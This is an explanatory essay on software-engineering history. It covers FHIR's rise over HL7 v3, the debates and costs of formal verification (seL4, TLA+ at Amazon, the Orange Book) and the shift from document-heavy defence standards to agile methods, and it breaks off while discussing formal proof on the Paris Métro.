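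In August 2011 Grahame Grieve, an Australian who had worked on HL7 version 3 for years, declared it a failure in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed*. He complained that the designers had to do all the modelling in advance and that changing it later was frighteningly expensive. The resulting models were too big to use without a large programme and expert insiders. The committee had also tried to satisfy too many kinds of implementer and satisfied none. People discovered only when they tried version 3 that agreeing on what data meant did not ensure they could use it in clinical work.

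Grieve saw value in version 3. It worked well for organisations prepared to adopt all of it, and it had produced a successful format for clinical documents, CDA. He also published a counter-argument, Health Intersections' *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* (2011), which pointed out that the heads of five or six national health-IT programmes cared enough to join HL7's review. But Ringholm's *RFH (Resources for Health)* (2011) gives low uptake of version 3 messaging as one reason for that review.

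Grieve's alternative, which became FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), started from the web interface of a commercial contact manager. It divided health data into small "resources", such as a lab report, that programs could exchange over the Web. His first draft covered little more than lab reports, but it was enough to exchange them. In *Letter to RFH Readers* (Grieve, 2011), he hoped that a programmer could look at it for a few minutes and say, "right, I understand this. Let's go build something."

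He kept most of version 3's ideas. Each resource still corresponded to the reference model, but programmers no longer had to work with it. "They benefit from the rigor without even seeing it," he wrote. As in HTML5, a few specialists did the difficult work for many users.

US regulators now prefer FHIR. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, requires makers of certified health software to offer interfaces that other programs can use "without special effort". In 2020 the government's health-IT office specified FHIR for these interfaces, at first only for reading data (ONC, 2020). US officials had required OSI while products were still scarce, but they waited nine years after Grieve's draft to require FHIR.

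The legal duty is limited. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes its certification programme as voluntary, and its *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* says that ONC's rules against blocking information do not force hospitals to install the certified interface. But policy is moving further towards FHIR. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the October 2026 rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 requirements. ONC says it is removing older requirements to build on FHIR. Federal agencies are also running 10-to-12-week tests of FHIR for prior authorization, in which an insurer approves a treatment beforehand. Pennic (2026), in *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*, says these tests prepare for mandates in 2027.

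Worldwide figures are rougher. HL7 and the software company Firely surveyed 101 experts in 63 countries for a 2026 report. Health Data Management's *Moving down the road to practical uses for interoperability* says 62 per cent reported active use of FHIR in their countries, but only 20 per cent called it their main standard. Among respondents whose countries regulate the matter, 80 per cent said that policy required or recommended FHIR. The previous year's survey, with 82 participants, put active use above 70 per cent, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey Highlights FHIR Momentum, Ongoing Implementation Challenges* (2025), but the drop is probably due to differences in who answered.

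ONC's *Hospital Use of APIs to Enable Data Sharing* (2026) found that 71 per cent of American hospitals let patients fetch their records through a standard interface such as FHIR in 2024. For administrative work such as scheduling and prior authorization, 87 per cent brought in data from other companies' software, but only 35 per cent used a standard interface for this. Hospitals thus used standard interfaces most for the task that regulators had pushed hardest, and elsewhere often kept the connections they already had. FHIR's simplicity made it practical to require, but that simplicity has not been enough to replace working systems everywhere.

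## Why has formal specification stayed rare in software?

FHIR's users could benefit from a rigorous model without seeing it. Advocates of formal specification wanted ordinary programmers to write the mathematics themselves and, ideally, to prove their code correct. In the mid-1970s, many computer scientists did not expect programs to grow much larger without these methods. Programs grew to tens of millions of lines even though few programmers took up the mathematics.

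### A car park in mathematics

Two of the best-known specification languages are VDM (the Vienna Development Method), which researchers at IBM's Vienna laboratory developed in the 1970s, and Z, which a group at Oxford developed soon afterwards. Both later became ISO standards. Engineers use both languages to describe, with sets and logic, the data a system holds and the operations that change it.

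Suppose a car park has 100 spaces and a counter at the gate. Without the special notation, the specification comes to this, where *count*′ means the value of *count* after the operation:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Always true | *count* is a whole number and 0 ≤ *count* ≤ 100 |
| At the start | *count* = 0 |
| A car enters | Allowed if *count* < 100; then *count*′ = *count* + 1 |
| A car leaves | Allowed if *count* > 0; then *count*′ = *count* − 1 |

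The first line is an invariant, a statement that must always be true. The engineer first proves that the other lines respect it. If *count* is a whole number below 100, it is at most 99, so adding one gives at most 100. Wing adds in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* that a mathematical basis lets engineers prove that a specification is realizable, meaning that some program could satisfy it.

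Suppose the programmer then writes `if count <= 100 then count := count + 1`. The engineer has to prove that the result is never above 100, and the proof fails because 100 becomes 101. A tester who tried only 0, 50 and 99 cars would have missed the mistake. A better tester would also have tried a full car park and found it in a minute, with far less work than the proof. Neither the proof nor the tests would have revealed that ten spaces are closed for repairs if the owner forgot to mention it.

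### Would anyone read the proofs?

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took eleven years for another mathematician to find the fatal flaw. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) used such cases to argue that a written proof does not settle much by itself. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues discuss the proof, restate it in their own terms and use the result elsewhere, which exposes errors. They argued that a proof about a program would get no such scrutiny. Even for a small program, it might run to dozens of pages and would be too dull for anyone to read, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

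They also doubted that anyone could specify real programs. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, and the requirements for working systems changed daily or even hourly. They saw no reason to believe that small proofs could be combined into large ones, or that a proof would still hold after a one-line change to the program.

The journal printed replies that November. Pomerantz and Glazer (1979), in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, were delighted. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, was grateful to learn why he didn't need to look for proofs of his company's programs. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, wrote in the same set of letters that he would rather have a program with two bugs now than a perfect one next year. In his experience, the expensive errors were in the specification, and a proof that the program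 met its specification would not catch them.

Two correspondents defended proof at length. Leslie Lamport compared programmers who relied on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing some diagrams. W. D. Maurer disputed the claim that nobody gets excited about a program proof, and his example also shows what proof can do that testing cannot. A colleague of his could not work out why an eleven-line program always stopped. The program sorted 100 numbers by comparing neighbours. If a pair was in order, it moved on one place, and if not, it swapped them and usually stepped back. Because its position *I* moved both up and down, it was not obvious that the program was making progress.

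Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw the answer, and he drove back to share it. Let *U* be the number of pairs in the whole list, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. Then the quantity 2*U* − *I* + 99 falls on every pass:

- With no swap, *I* rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- With a swap and a step back, *U* and *I* both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 2 and rises by 1.
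- With a swap at the very start of the list, *U* falls by 1 and *I* rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

A whole number that never goes below zero cannot keep falling forever, so the program must stop. One hundred numbers have 4,950 pairs, so the program stops within 10,000 passes for every possible order of the numbers, which is more orders than any tester could try.

De Millo and his co-authors answered that this helped their case. Maurer had thought about the program for pleasure because it was short and elegant, and they doubted he would do the same for a report-writing routine in an accounting package. Maurer put the cost of proving a two-page cheque-writing program correct at about $10,000 and admitted that this was not cost-effective.

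The argument about readers has held up least well. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and that people could come to trust a proof checker in the same way, which is roughly what happened. The objections about cost and changing requirements were stronger. De Millo and his co-authors also asked for objective evidence that proof found errors as well as ordinary testing did, and in 1979 supporters of proof had little beyond their own testimony. Lamport later complained, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), that the paper had compared sensible engineering with a version of verification that only naive people advocated, though he conceded that there had been quite a few such people.

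### How did software get reliable anyway?

Tony Hoare invented one of the standard ways to prove programs correct, but in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) acknowledged that the 1970s warnings about unreliable software had been wrong. He wrote that only ten or so of the several thousand deaths that investigators had reliably linked to dependence on computers came from software errors. Telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines of code, almost none of it proved correct, while engineers made thousands of updates a year.

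He answered that software engineers had used the same methods as other engineers. Managers made designers explain their work to experienced colleagues at each stage and had them revise it if the colleagues were not convinced. Companies planned severe tests early and treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in how the team worked, as a good factory does when a part fails inspection.

The success of debugging was harder to explain, since correcting each error as it turns up does nothing about the source of errors. Hoare suggested that some errors cause failures right away, so programmers soon find and fix them, while far more errors hardly ever cause a failure. Most customers use a program in the same few ways, which rarely trigger errors elsewhere in the code. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, each so obscure that it would recur only once in 5,000 years. The program must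 then contain about half a million such errors. Correcting every one that appeared would take a thousand years to cut the error rate by a fifth, so it makes sense to leave them alone.

Engineers also designed software to tolerate errors. Programmers checked for conditions that should never arise, and telephone exchanges ran "software audits" that reset any suspicious data to safe values. In one type of system, these audits lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. Resetting data can drop an occasional call, which a telephone network can tolerate, but Hoare would not have recommended the technique for air traffic control.

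He drew on conversations with programmers and managers at companies such as IBM and Digital, and he called the division of bugs into two kinds a conjecture that somebody should check. The conjecture also depends on users following familiar paths. An attacker looks for errors that nobody else has encountered, so the bugs that ordinary users rarely trigger matter a great deal for security.

Hoare credited the theory with giving programmers type checking, in which the compiler rejects operations that make no sense for a given kind of data, and structured programming, which eliminates jumps from one part of a program to another. IBM's senior managers agreed to require structured programming only after they learned of a theorem showing that any program could be written that way. Programmers had adopted some of the results of formal research without the proofs. More than twenty years later, Cook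 (2018) observed in *Software quality* that Hoare's question still stood, since systems had become much larger and formal methods were still not widely used.

### What a full proof costs

The best figures on cost come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers in Australia finished verifying in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a fault in it can undo every protection elsewhere in the system. seL4 is very small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly.

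*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a two-step proof about a kernel. The team had an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, and a much more detailed specification that a program translated from a prototype. They proved in Isabelle that the detailed specification does only what the abstract one allows, and then that the C code never departs from the detailed specification. The proof implies that the kernel cannot crash or get stuck in an endless loop, and that no program can subvert it with a malformed request.

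The proof depended on the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the handling of memory caches being correct. It covered 7,500 lines of C and left out about 1,200 lines that start the machine up, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program, so they no longer had to assume the compiler was correct.

The seL4 proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 to design and write the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team estimated that a second kernel would need six person-years for the proof and two for everything else, about twice the effort of an ordinary kernel without special assurance. Jackson and Wing had estimated that proof takes ten times as much effort as specification. For seL4, the abstract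 specification took four person-months, and the proof specific to the kernel took 33 times as much.

For this money, the team's proof found 144 defects in the C code, beyond the 16 that student projects and work on a second version had turned up before verification began in earnest. Most were typing slips or misreadings of the specification, though many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. This only partly answers the 1979 challenge, because nobody had put comparable effort into testing the same code. CompCert, the verified C compiler, provides stronger evidence. The seL4 project quotes researchers who tried to break a range of compilers with randomly generated programs. As of early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert was the only one they had not caught generating wrong code. The seL4 team still runs tests, partly to check the proof's assumptions.

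The cost of changing seL4 depended much less on the amount of new code than on how many other parts it affected:

| Change to seL4 | Size | Extra proof work |
|---|---|---|
| A request that combines several existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12 per cent of the prototype's code and added 37 per cent | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
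| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5 per cent of the code | About one person-year |

The last change took a lot of work because the proof had relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under careful conditions. After the change, the kernel did both all the time, and the team had to prove many of its invariants again. De Millo and his co-authors were therefore wrong that a proof would never carry over to a modified program, but some small changes came close to requiring a new proof. A company that alters its product every week could not easily keep redoing proofs on this scale.

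Industrial figures are harder to interpret. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and three colleagues published a survey of 62 industrial projects that had used formal methods. Ninety-two per cent reported better quality, and more reported savings in time and money than increases. But the respondents were judging their own choices, and they had all finished a project and were willing to talk about it. Teams that gave up early would probably not have appeared. Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020), in *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, put 30 questions to 130 experts in formal methods, including three Turing Award winners. Their answers are a poor guide to why other people don't use these methods. Formal Methods Europe's *New survey papers on formal methods* (2020) lists a second survey from that year, of professionals in Europe and North America, but it also covered a specialised field, systems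 that people must be able to depend on. None of these samples can show what share of all software projects uses formal methods.

### The grade that nobody bought

The US armed forces wanted proof because computers began to serve many people at once in the 1960s, which put secret files in the same memory as the programs of users who had no right to see them. A user cleared for secret material could read secret, confidential and unclassified files but not top-secret ones. This rule was much harder to enforce than to state. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, recount that an official task force warned in 1970 that operating systems were too large for anyone to test under every condition. Two years later, a panel for the Air Force reported that every team that had tried to break into an existing system had succeeded. The panel proposed a security kernel, a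 program small enough to analyse completely that would check every attempt to access data.

The panel estimated that the lack of secure systems cost $100 million a year. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, notes that the panel expected the government to write requirements and suppliers to meet them, and that it hardly mentioned the commercial computer industry, for which the government was one customer among many. In the late 1970s the Defense Department decided instead to grade commercial products. Its criteria, known as the Orange Book for the colour of the cover, took their final form in 1983.

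A company seeking the top grade, A1, had to write a formal model of its security rules and a formal specification of the design, and prove that the two agreed. It had to show only informally that the code followed the design, so A1 required less proof than the seL4 team later produced.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s trying to reach A1 with a security kernel for its VAX machines. As Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, the kernel divided one computer into several virtual ones, kept them apart and controlled what they shared. Customers could still run Digital's ordinary operating systems and applications on the virtual machines. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 because it expected too few sales, even though the work was nearly finished and customers were already trying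 it out.

Most buyers wanted up-to-date machines with good networking and plenty of software, at an ordinary price. Even the government asked most of its agencies only for C2, a much lower grade, by 1992. C2 required individual logins, control over who could open a file, and a record of what users did. A company could add these to an operating system it already sold without writing a formal specification. Export controls made A1 systems harder to sell abroad, and the US government even classed some theorem-proving programs as auxiliary military equipment. MacKenzie and Pottinger conclude that the market undercut the effort to build highly assured systems, and Lipner writes that the government and industry eventually abandoned most of the Orange Book and its underlying security model.

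As with GOSIP, officials had endorsed a demanding standard while leaving buyers an easier choice. Unlike the VAX kernel, though, some OSI products had reached the market. The kernel's main legacy was what engineers learned from it. Two decades later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012) still drew on its layered design and access controls in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

### The lighter forms that spread

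Outside a few fields such as aircraft, railways and chips, most of the formal methods that spread gave an answer without a hand-built proof. Jackson and Wing, who had argued for such methods in 1996, thought treating Z as a general mathematical notation was a mistake because it made Z harder for a computer to analyse. They also thought that tests missing so many existing bugs was a bigger problem than the familiar complaint that tests cannot show the absence of bugs.

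They admitted that nobody knew very well how to fit several partial specifications together, but partial specifications were often all that engineers had. *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications* (Easterbrook and Callahan, 1997) described the work of NASA contractors who check other people's designs. The contractors had to work fast, from incomplete documents in whatever notation the designers had chosen, and lightweight formal methods looked promising for the job.

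Type checking is the most widely used lightweight method. Hoare thought that no programmer working on a very large, constantly changing program would want to give it up.

A model checker goes further by exploring every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. The engineer writes the model and a property that should hold in every state. Suppose the car park now has two gates that share one counter. Each gate reads the counter and, if there is room, lets a car in and records the new total. With one space left, both gates might read 99 before either records a new total. Both would then admit a car and record 100, although the car park would hold 101 cars.

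The two gates take four steps in total, which can happen in six orders, and four of those orders let in one car too many. A tester could easily run the real gates for weeks without seeing this fault, because it appears only when both gates act within the same instant. A model checker tries all six orders and prints the steps that lead to the fault. It can do this on a model with only two parking spaces, which keeps the number of states small. But the checker cannot show that the programmer's code matches the model.

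Hoare had recommended formal methods for this kind of error, because timing faults can go undetected in tests for years and then cost millions. Amazon began using formal methods for the same kind of error in 2011, in the systems that store its cloud customers' data on thousands of machines. Its engineers chose TLA+, a specification language that Lamport had designed long after his 1979 letter, and relied mainly on its model checker instead of writing proofs.

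Chris Newcombe and five colleagues at Amazon reported the results in 2015. In S3, the company's main storage service, they found two bugs in a network algorithm, another in the way S3 moved data between machines, and then one more in the first proposed fix. A 939-line model of the database DynamoDB exposed three bugs, one of which took at least 35 steps to reach. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed that one. A model of only 102 lines exposed three more bugs in a service that manages virtual disks.

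New users needed two to three weeks to learn TLA+ and get something useful from it. The engineers who promoted it inside Amazon avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", which they expected to put people off, and presented it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". These accounts come from enthusiasts, like those in the surveys, but they include specific bugs in systems Amazon had already tested hard. The engineers also valued TLA+ because it let them speed up delicate algorithms without fear of breaking them.

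By 2025 many teams at Amazon used P, according to Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of machines that send each other messages. Amazon's programmers already thought about their services this way, so P was easier to adopt than TLA+. The S3 team used it to check a redesign that made sure customers always saw the latest version of their data. Teams could also compare a running service's logs with its P model to check whether the service behaved as the model specified. Amazon kept full proof for smaller pieces of software where a mistake would be especially serious, such as the rules that decide who can access what.

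## Why did document-heavy development methods give way to agile ones?

Many buyers asked programmers for a complete specification in English, though few asked for one in mathematics. From February 1988, the US Department of Defense's *Defense System Software Development*, better known as DOD-STD-2167A, set the rules for contractors who wrote military software. The department wanted to track progress long before there was a program to try, so it asked for documents.

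### What contractors had to write

A contractor that followed the standard in order went through four stages before coding:

| Stage | Main documents | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements and design | Development plan, system design, draft software and interface requirements | System Requirements Review, System Design Review |
| Software requirements | Complete software and interface requirements | Software Specification Review |
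| Preliminary design | Outline of the software design, draft interface design, test plan | Preliminary Design Review |
| Detailed design | Full software and interface designs, description of each formal test | Critical Design Review |

That makes eight kinds of document, and the contractor had to write new versions of several of them for each major piece of software. The full list had 16, plus two forms for proposing changes. Once the department had approved the development plan, the contractor needed the department's permission to change anything in it except the schedule. The people responsible for evaluating a document could not be the people who wrote it, and their checks included whether its punctuation followed the Government Printing Office's style manual, among other things.

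The written standard allowed stages to overlap or repeat, and officials were supposed to delete requirements that did not suit a project. But the reviews still came in a fixed order, and many readers concluded that the department wanted each stage done once.

The Capability Maturity Model, another heavyweight method, was published by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s. It graded whole organisations on a scale of one to five. At level 1, success depended on individual effort. By level 3 the organisation had a written process that all its projects followed, and at level 5 it used measurements to keep improving that process. The model did not dictate the order of work. *Using CMMI together with agile software development* found 81 studies of teams combining the model's successor, CMMI, with agile methods, though the evidence in them was weak.

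A document-heavy method can still be iterative. The Rational Unified Process, which the company Rational and its clients created in the mid-1990s, had a long catalogue of roles and documents that each project could choose from, but it also divided the work into repeated cycles and dealt with the riskiest parts early.

### What Royce recommended

Textbooks often trace the single pass, or "waterfall", to Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*. Royce drew a sequence that ran from requirements through analysis, design and coding to testing. But after nine years working on software for spacecraft missions, he thought that carrying it out this way "is risky and invites failure". Engineers could only estimate a program's speed and memory use until they tested it at the end. If it was too slow, they might have to change the design or even the requirements,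 and he expected the project to overrun by up to 100 per cent.

His best-known remedy was to build the program twice. In a 30-month project, a team might spend ten months on a small pilot version and use what it learned to build the final version. He also wanted the customer to make formal commitments at several points before delivery.

Royce called the sequence "fundamentally sound" and wanted managers to enforce documentation ruthlessly, so the claim by some agile advocates that he was an ally is also misleading. He thought a 30-page specification would do for $5 million of hardware, but he wanted about 1,500 pages for $5 million of software. If a project's documents were in a bad state, his first recommendation was to replace its managers. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* argues that both popular readings of Royce's paper are wrong.

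Software teams were already using short, repeated cycles in the early 1960s. *Iterative and Incremental Development* (Larman and Basili, 2003) describes half-day cycles on NASA's Project Mercury, with programmers writing tests before code. In the 1970s, IBM built the command system for the first US Trident submarine, more than a million lines of code, in four cycles of about six months. The contract carried a penalty of $100,000 for each day of delay.

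Defence rules nevertheless favoured the single pass. In 1987 a task force under Fred Brooks, a prominent software engineer, told the department that its draft standard, 2167A, still reinforced a "document-driven, specify-then-build approach" that had caused many of its software problems. The main creator of the original 1985 standard later told an interviewer that he regretted it. The people he had asked at the time had called the single pass excellent, and nobody had mentioned the alternative.

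In December 1994 the US Department of Defense replaced 2167A with *MIL-STD-498*, which gave contractors more freedom over documents and made it easier to build in increments. The OSI mandate had failed partly because agencies could avoid it, but 2167A was harder to avoid because it was written into defence contracts. The department gave up on 2167A after seeing the results.

Commercial programmers were moving the same way. Scrum began at Easel Corporation in the early 1990s, and Extreme Programming matured on a Chrysler payroll project that Kent Beck joined in 1996. In February 2001, 17 advocates of such methods met in Utah and wrote the Agile Manifesto. They valued working software over comprehensive documentation, responding to change over following a plan, people over processes, and collaborating with customers over negotiating contracts. The signatories also acknowledged, in a sentence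 people tend to forget, that the things they ranked second had value (quoted in slides from the USC Center for Software Engineering, 2005).

### Why short cycles help

Suppose a company orders a system for booking leave. Under the specification, each request goes to the employee's manager, and nobody mentions that one employee in ten has two managers. If staff first see the system after a year, the developers will have built the mistake into the database, the screens, the manual and the tests. If the developers instead show a rough request form to 20 randomly chosen employees after two weeks, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of them has two managers and can point out the mistake. The developers then have only two weeks of work to revise.

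David Parnas and Paul Clements admired the ideal of a complete specification, but argued in 1986 that users seldom know exactly what they want and that many details emerge only during the building. The software engineer Barry Boehm warned that an overspecified plan constrains developers even when little changes, and causes disputes, rework and delay when a lot changes.

Each cycle has its own costs, because somebody has to test the new version and customers have to look at it. A team that can release in an hour can afford to do so every week, but one that must retrain 5,000 clerks each time cannot. (Some programmers now write detailed specifications first again, for AI agents to turn into code.)

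The argument for learning from users fails when nobody can correct an error after release. Suppose a hospital's infusion pump has a fault that causes an overdose once in 100,000 uses. A trial of 1,000 uses has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it. If the fault appears, a patient may die before the maker can correct it. Short release cycles are good at exposing errors that users notice quickly and can tolerate for a week.

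Developers can still work in short cycles before release. IBM built the space shuttle's main flight software in 17 cycles over 31 months because NASA kept changing the requirements, and the engineers could learn from each version without astronauts having to fly it. Fowler used this same software as his example of a heavyweight method that suited its users, but the requirements became stable only later.

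### Did agile projects do better?

Dybå and Dingsøyr (2008), in *Empirical studies of agile software development*, searched for research published up to 2005. They found 1,996 studies and kept 36 that met their standards. Four had compared the productivity of agile and traditional teams, in each case with Extreme Programming or something based on it:

| Comparison | Agile team's output of code | Problem |
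|---|---|---|
| Fifteen teams building comparable products | 337% higher | The agile teams wrote far more code but delivered no more functions |
| Two similar projects | 42% higher | The difference had almost vanished by the last cycle |
| Old and new releases of one product | 46% higher | Three members of the agile team had worked on the old release |
| Two one-semester courses | 44% lower | Nobody measured the hours worked |

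Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, since a better programmer may need fewer of them. Results on quality also varied. One team had 35 per cent better quality after release than its predecessor, whereas a comparison of ten agile and ten traditional teams found no difference. Dybå and Dingsøyr rated the evidence very weak overall. Of the 33 original studies, 23 had no comparison group, and hardly any looked at Scrum, which was already popular. A later review, *Empirical Evidence on Benefits of Agile Methods*, still found far less evidence than the popularity of these methods would suggest.

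Developers' preferences were clearer. In one survey of 122 people, 95 per cent of those using Extreme Programming wanted their company to stick with its current process, compared with 40 per cent at companies without agile methods. People who like a method will keep using it whether or not it makes them more productive.

In *Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?*, Jørgensen (2018) found that agile methods did better than non-agile ones on large projects, though Dybå and Dingsøyr doubted that they were the best choice for such projects. He asked people at a 2015 seminar in Oslo to rate their latest project on client benefits, cost and time, which gave him data on 101 Norwegian projects. Among projects with budgets below €1 million, 72 per cent of agile ones and 60 per cent of non-agile ones were rated at least acceptable on all three. Above that budget, 13 of 24 agile projects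 and none of the nine non-agile ones met that standard.

Nine projects are too few to support a firm conclusion, and more capable companies may have been more likely to choose agile methods. The respondents were also judging their own work. Jørgensen mentions earlier research in which believers in agile methods saw support for them even in random data. Some people decide after a project fails that it was never truly agile.

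The failure rates that advocates quote are even weaker evidence. Larman and Basili repeat a claim that, in a $37 billion sample of defence projects, 75 per cent failed or were never used. They cite a 1999 conference paper, but do not explain how the sample was chosen or give a figure for projects that used short cycles. They also rely on the Standish Group, a consultancy whose reports on project failure are widely quoted. Jørgensen distrusts its survey methods. Until recently the group also defined success as delivering the specified functions on time and within budget, so dropping a useless function at the customer's request could count against the method a team used.

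### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Many companies require a senior manager or a change advisory board to approve significant changes to live software. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a report from a research programme at Google, found no evidence that changes failed less often at organisations with such a process. Survey respondents from these organisations were also 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier.

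The figure of 2.6 exaggerates the case against approval. DORA's measure of performance includes how quickly and how often teams release software, and waiting for a board's approval slows them down. Companies may also have set up boards because their changes kept failing. The finding on failure rates is more relevant, but it also comes from a survey.

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, draws on records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6 per cent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 per cent of major changes, although firms scrutinised the major ones more. Review boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and some rejected none all year. But major changes are harder, and the records don't show how many would have failed without a board. Firms with more agile projects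 and smaller, more frequent releases had fewer incidents, as did firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year.

This evidence counts much more against approval by people far from the work than against checking itself. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends replacing such approval with a colleague's review of each change and automated tests that look for faults. This still satisfies the common legal requirement that nobody approve their own change.

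### When is planning worth the effort?

Boehm and Richard Turner argued in their 2003 book *Balancing Agility and Discipline* that each approach has a "home ground". They proposed five criteria for telling which one a project is on. Here they are for two invented products, a recipe-sharing website and the infusion pump:

| Criterion | Recipe website | Infusion pump |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality: what a fault can cost | Some annoyance | A life, or many, since every pump runs the same software |
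| Size of the team | 8 people | 100 people, including hardware engineers |
| Rate of change in requirements | 30% a month | 1% a month |
| Skill | Mostly experienced developers | A few experts and many people who need clear instructions |
| Culture | People like freedom to improvise | People like clear roles and procedures |

The website suits agile development by every criterion. Its developers can release a new search page on Monday and withdraw it on Tuesday. The pump's makers need to decide the dose limits and alarms in advance and keep evidence that they tested each one, much as makers of certified aircraft software do.

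Real projects are rarely so consistent. Boehm and Turner suggested separating the parts of a system and matching the method to the risks of each. The pump's makers could test screen layouts with nurses on a simulator every two weeks while keeping the dose calculation under strict control. In his 2005 slides, Boehm favoured short increments and early testing even for large networks of military systems. He criticised only the agile habit of designing just for the current increment, because a large system is expensive to redesign later.

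### How agile methods grew heavier

Scrum started with few rules. A team works in short sprints from a list of wanted features, meets briefly every day and shows the result at the end of each sprint. The team has a product owner, who decides what comes next, and a scrum master, who removes obstacles. Both roles soon became job titles, and from the early 2000s people could become a Certified ScrumMaster after a course of about two days.

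Large companies also needed a way to coordinate dozens of teams. One study of three companies found that keeping the older system of management checkpoints helped agile teams work with other teams and with marketing. The Scaled Agile Framework, which appeared in 2011, added much more coordination. It groups 50 to 125 people into an "agile release train" with its own chief engineer and has them plan the next 8 to 12 weeks together. A programmer may attend a short meeting every morning, as in the original Scrum, while following a plan that a hundred people agreed on two months earlier.

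## Where have heavyweight safety methods lasted?

In some industries, engineers still complete a full specification, proof or safety argument before they release a product, long after agile methods spread through most other software. They do so under very different kinds of pressure:

| Field | What engineers produce | Who requires it | Who pays for a failure | What fixed the practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
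| Intel processors | Proofs that circuits give the right results | Nobody outside Intel | Intel | The Pentium division bug of 1994 |
| Driverless trains on Paris Métro line 14 | Proofs about the software that prevents collisions | RATP, the operator, as the buyer | Passengers, then RATP and its supplier | Doubts about relying on tests for an earlier line in the 1980s |
| Airliner software | Evidence for up to 71 objectives | Aviation regulators | Passengers and crew, then the manufacturer and airline | The growing complexity of aircraft software in the late 1970s |
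| British offshore platforms | A safety case for each installation | The law | Workers, then the operator | The Piper Alpha fire of 1988 |

### Chips: proof without a regulator

In the summer of 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found small errors in his sums of the reciprocals of prime numbers. By October he had traced them to the division circuit in Intel's new Pentium processor. The fault was easy to reproduce. A flawed Pentium gave 256 instead of 0 when someone divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, multiplied the answer by 3,145,727 and subtracted the result from 4,195,835.

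The Pentium did a kind of long division, choosing each digit of the answer from a table using the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. Five of the table's 2,048 cells contained 0 instead of 2, so the chip occasionally chose a wrong digit and could not correct the error later. Testers were unlikely to find this by trying examples, because there are about 10³⁸ pairs of double-precision numbers, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10²² years. A proof is much more manageable because engineers can work out which digits keep the remainder within bounds, then have a computer check every cell of the table against that rule.

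Intel had found the fault itself that summer and planned to correct it in later chips. It estimated that an average spreadsheet user would get a wrong answer once in 27,000 years. By Hoare's reasoning about rare errors, the fault was not worth fixing. But customers were furious, IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers, and on 20 December Intel offered a new chip to anyone who asked. Intel took a charge of $475 million for the replacements and unsold stock. A software company could have sent out a corrected version, but Intel could not repair a circuit already in a customer's computer.

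Chipmakers adopted formal verification without a regulator requiring it. At AMD, Intel's main rival, researchers proved in 1995 that the division routine for the forthcoming K5 processor was correct. Intel hired specialists in formal verification, and Bob Bentley, who worked on testing its chips, reported in 2001 that their methods had found more than 100 bugs in the Pentium 4 design. For the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions, Intel's engineers relied mainly on proof and dropped their usual testing. The chip was released in 2008. Roope Kaivola and his colleagues estimated that the work took about 20 person-years, the same as for seL4. At $300,000 per person-year, that would come to $6 million, little more than 1 per cent of what the Pentium bug cost.

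Intel could have gone back to testing alone, so its continued use of proof is good evidence that the method was worth the money. But its engineers still tested other parts of the chip, and they had proved only that instructions gave the right results. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that let an attacker work out secret data from side effects such as how long a processor takes to fetch something from memory, even if the chip does all its arithmetic correctly.

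### Trains: proof for a demanding buyer

In the 1980s RATP, which runs the Paris Métro, used proof to check a system that let trains on the RER A suburban line run closer together. RATP later ordered a driverless line, and the supplier, Matra Transport, wrote its safety-critical software with the B method. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who originated Z, had developed B.

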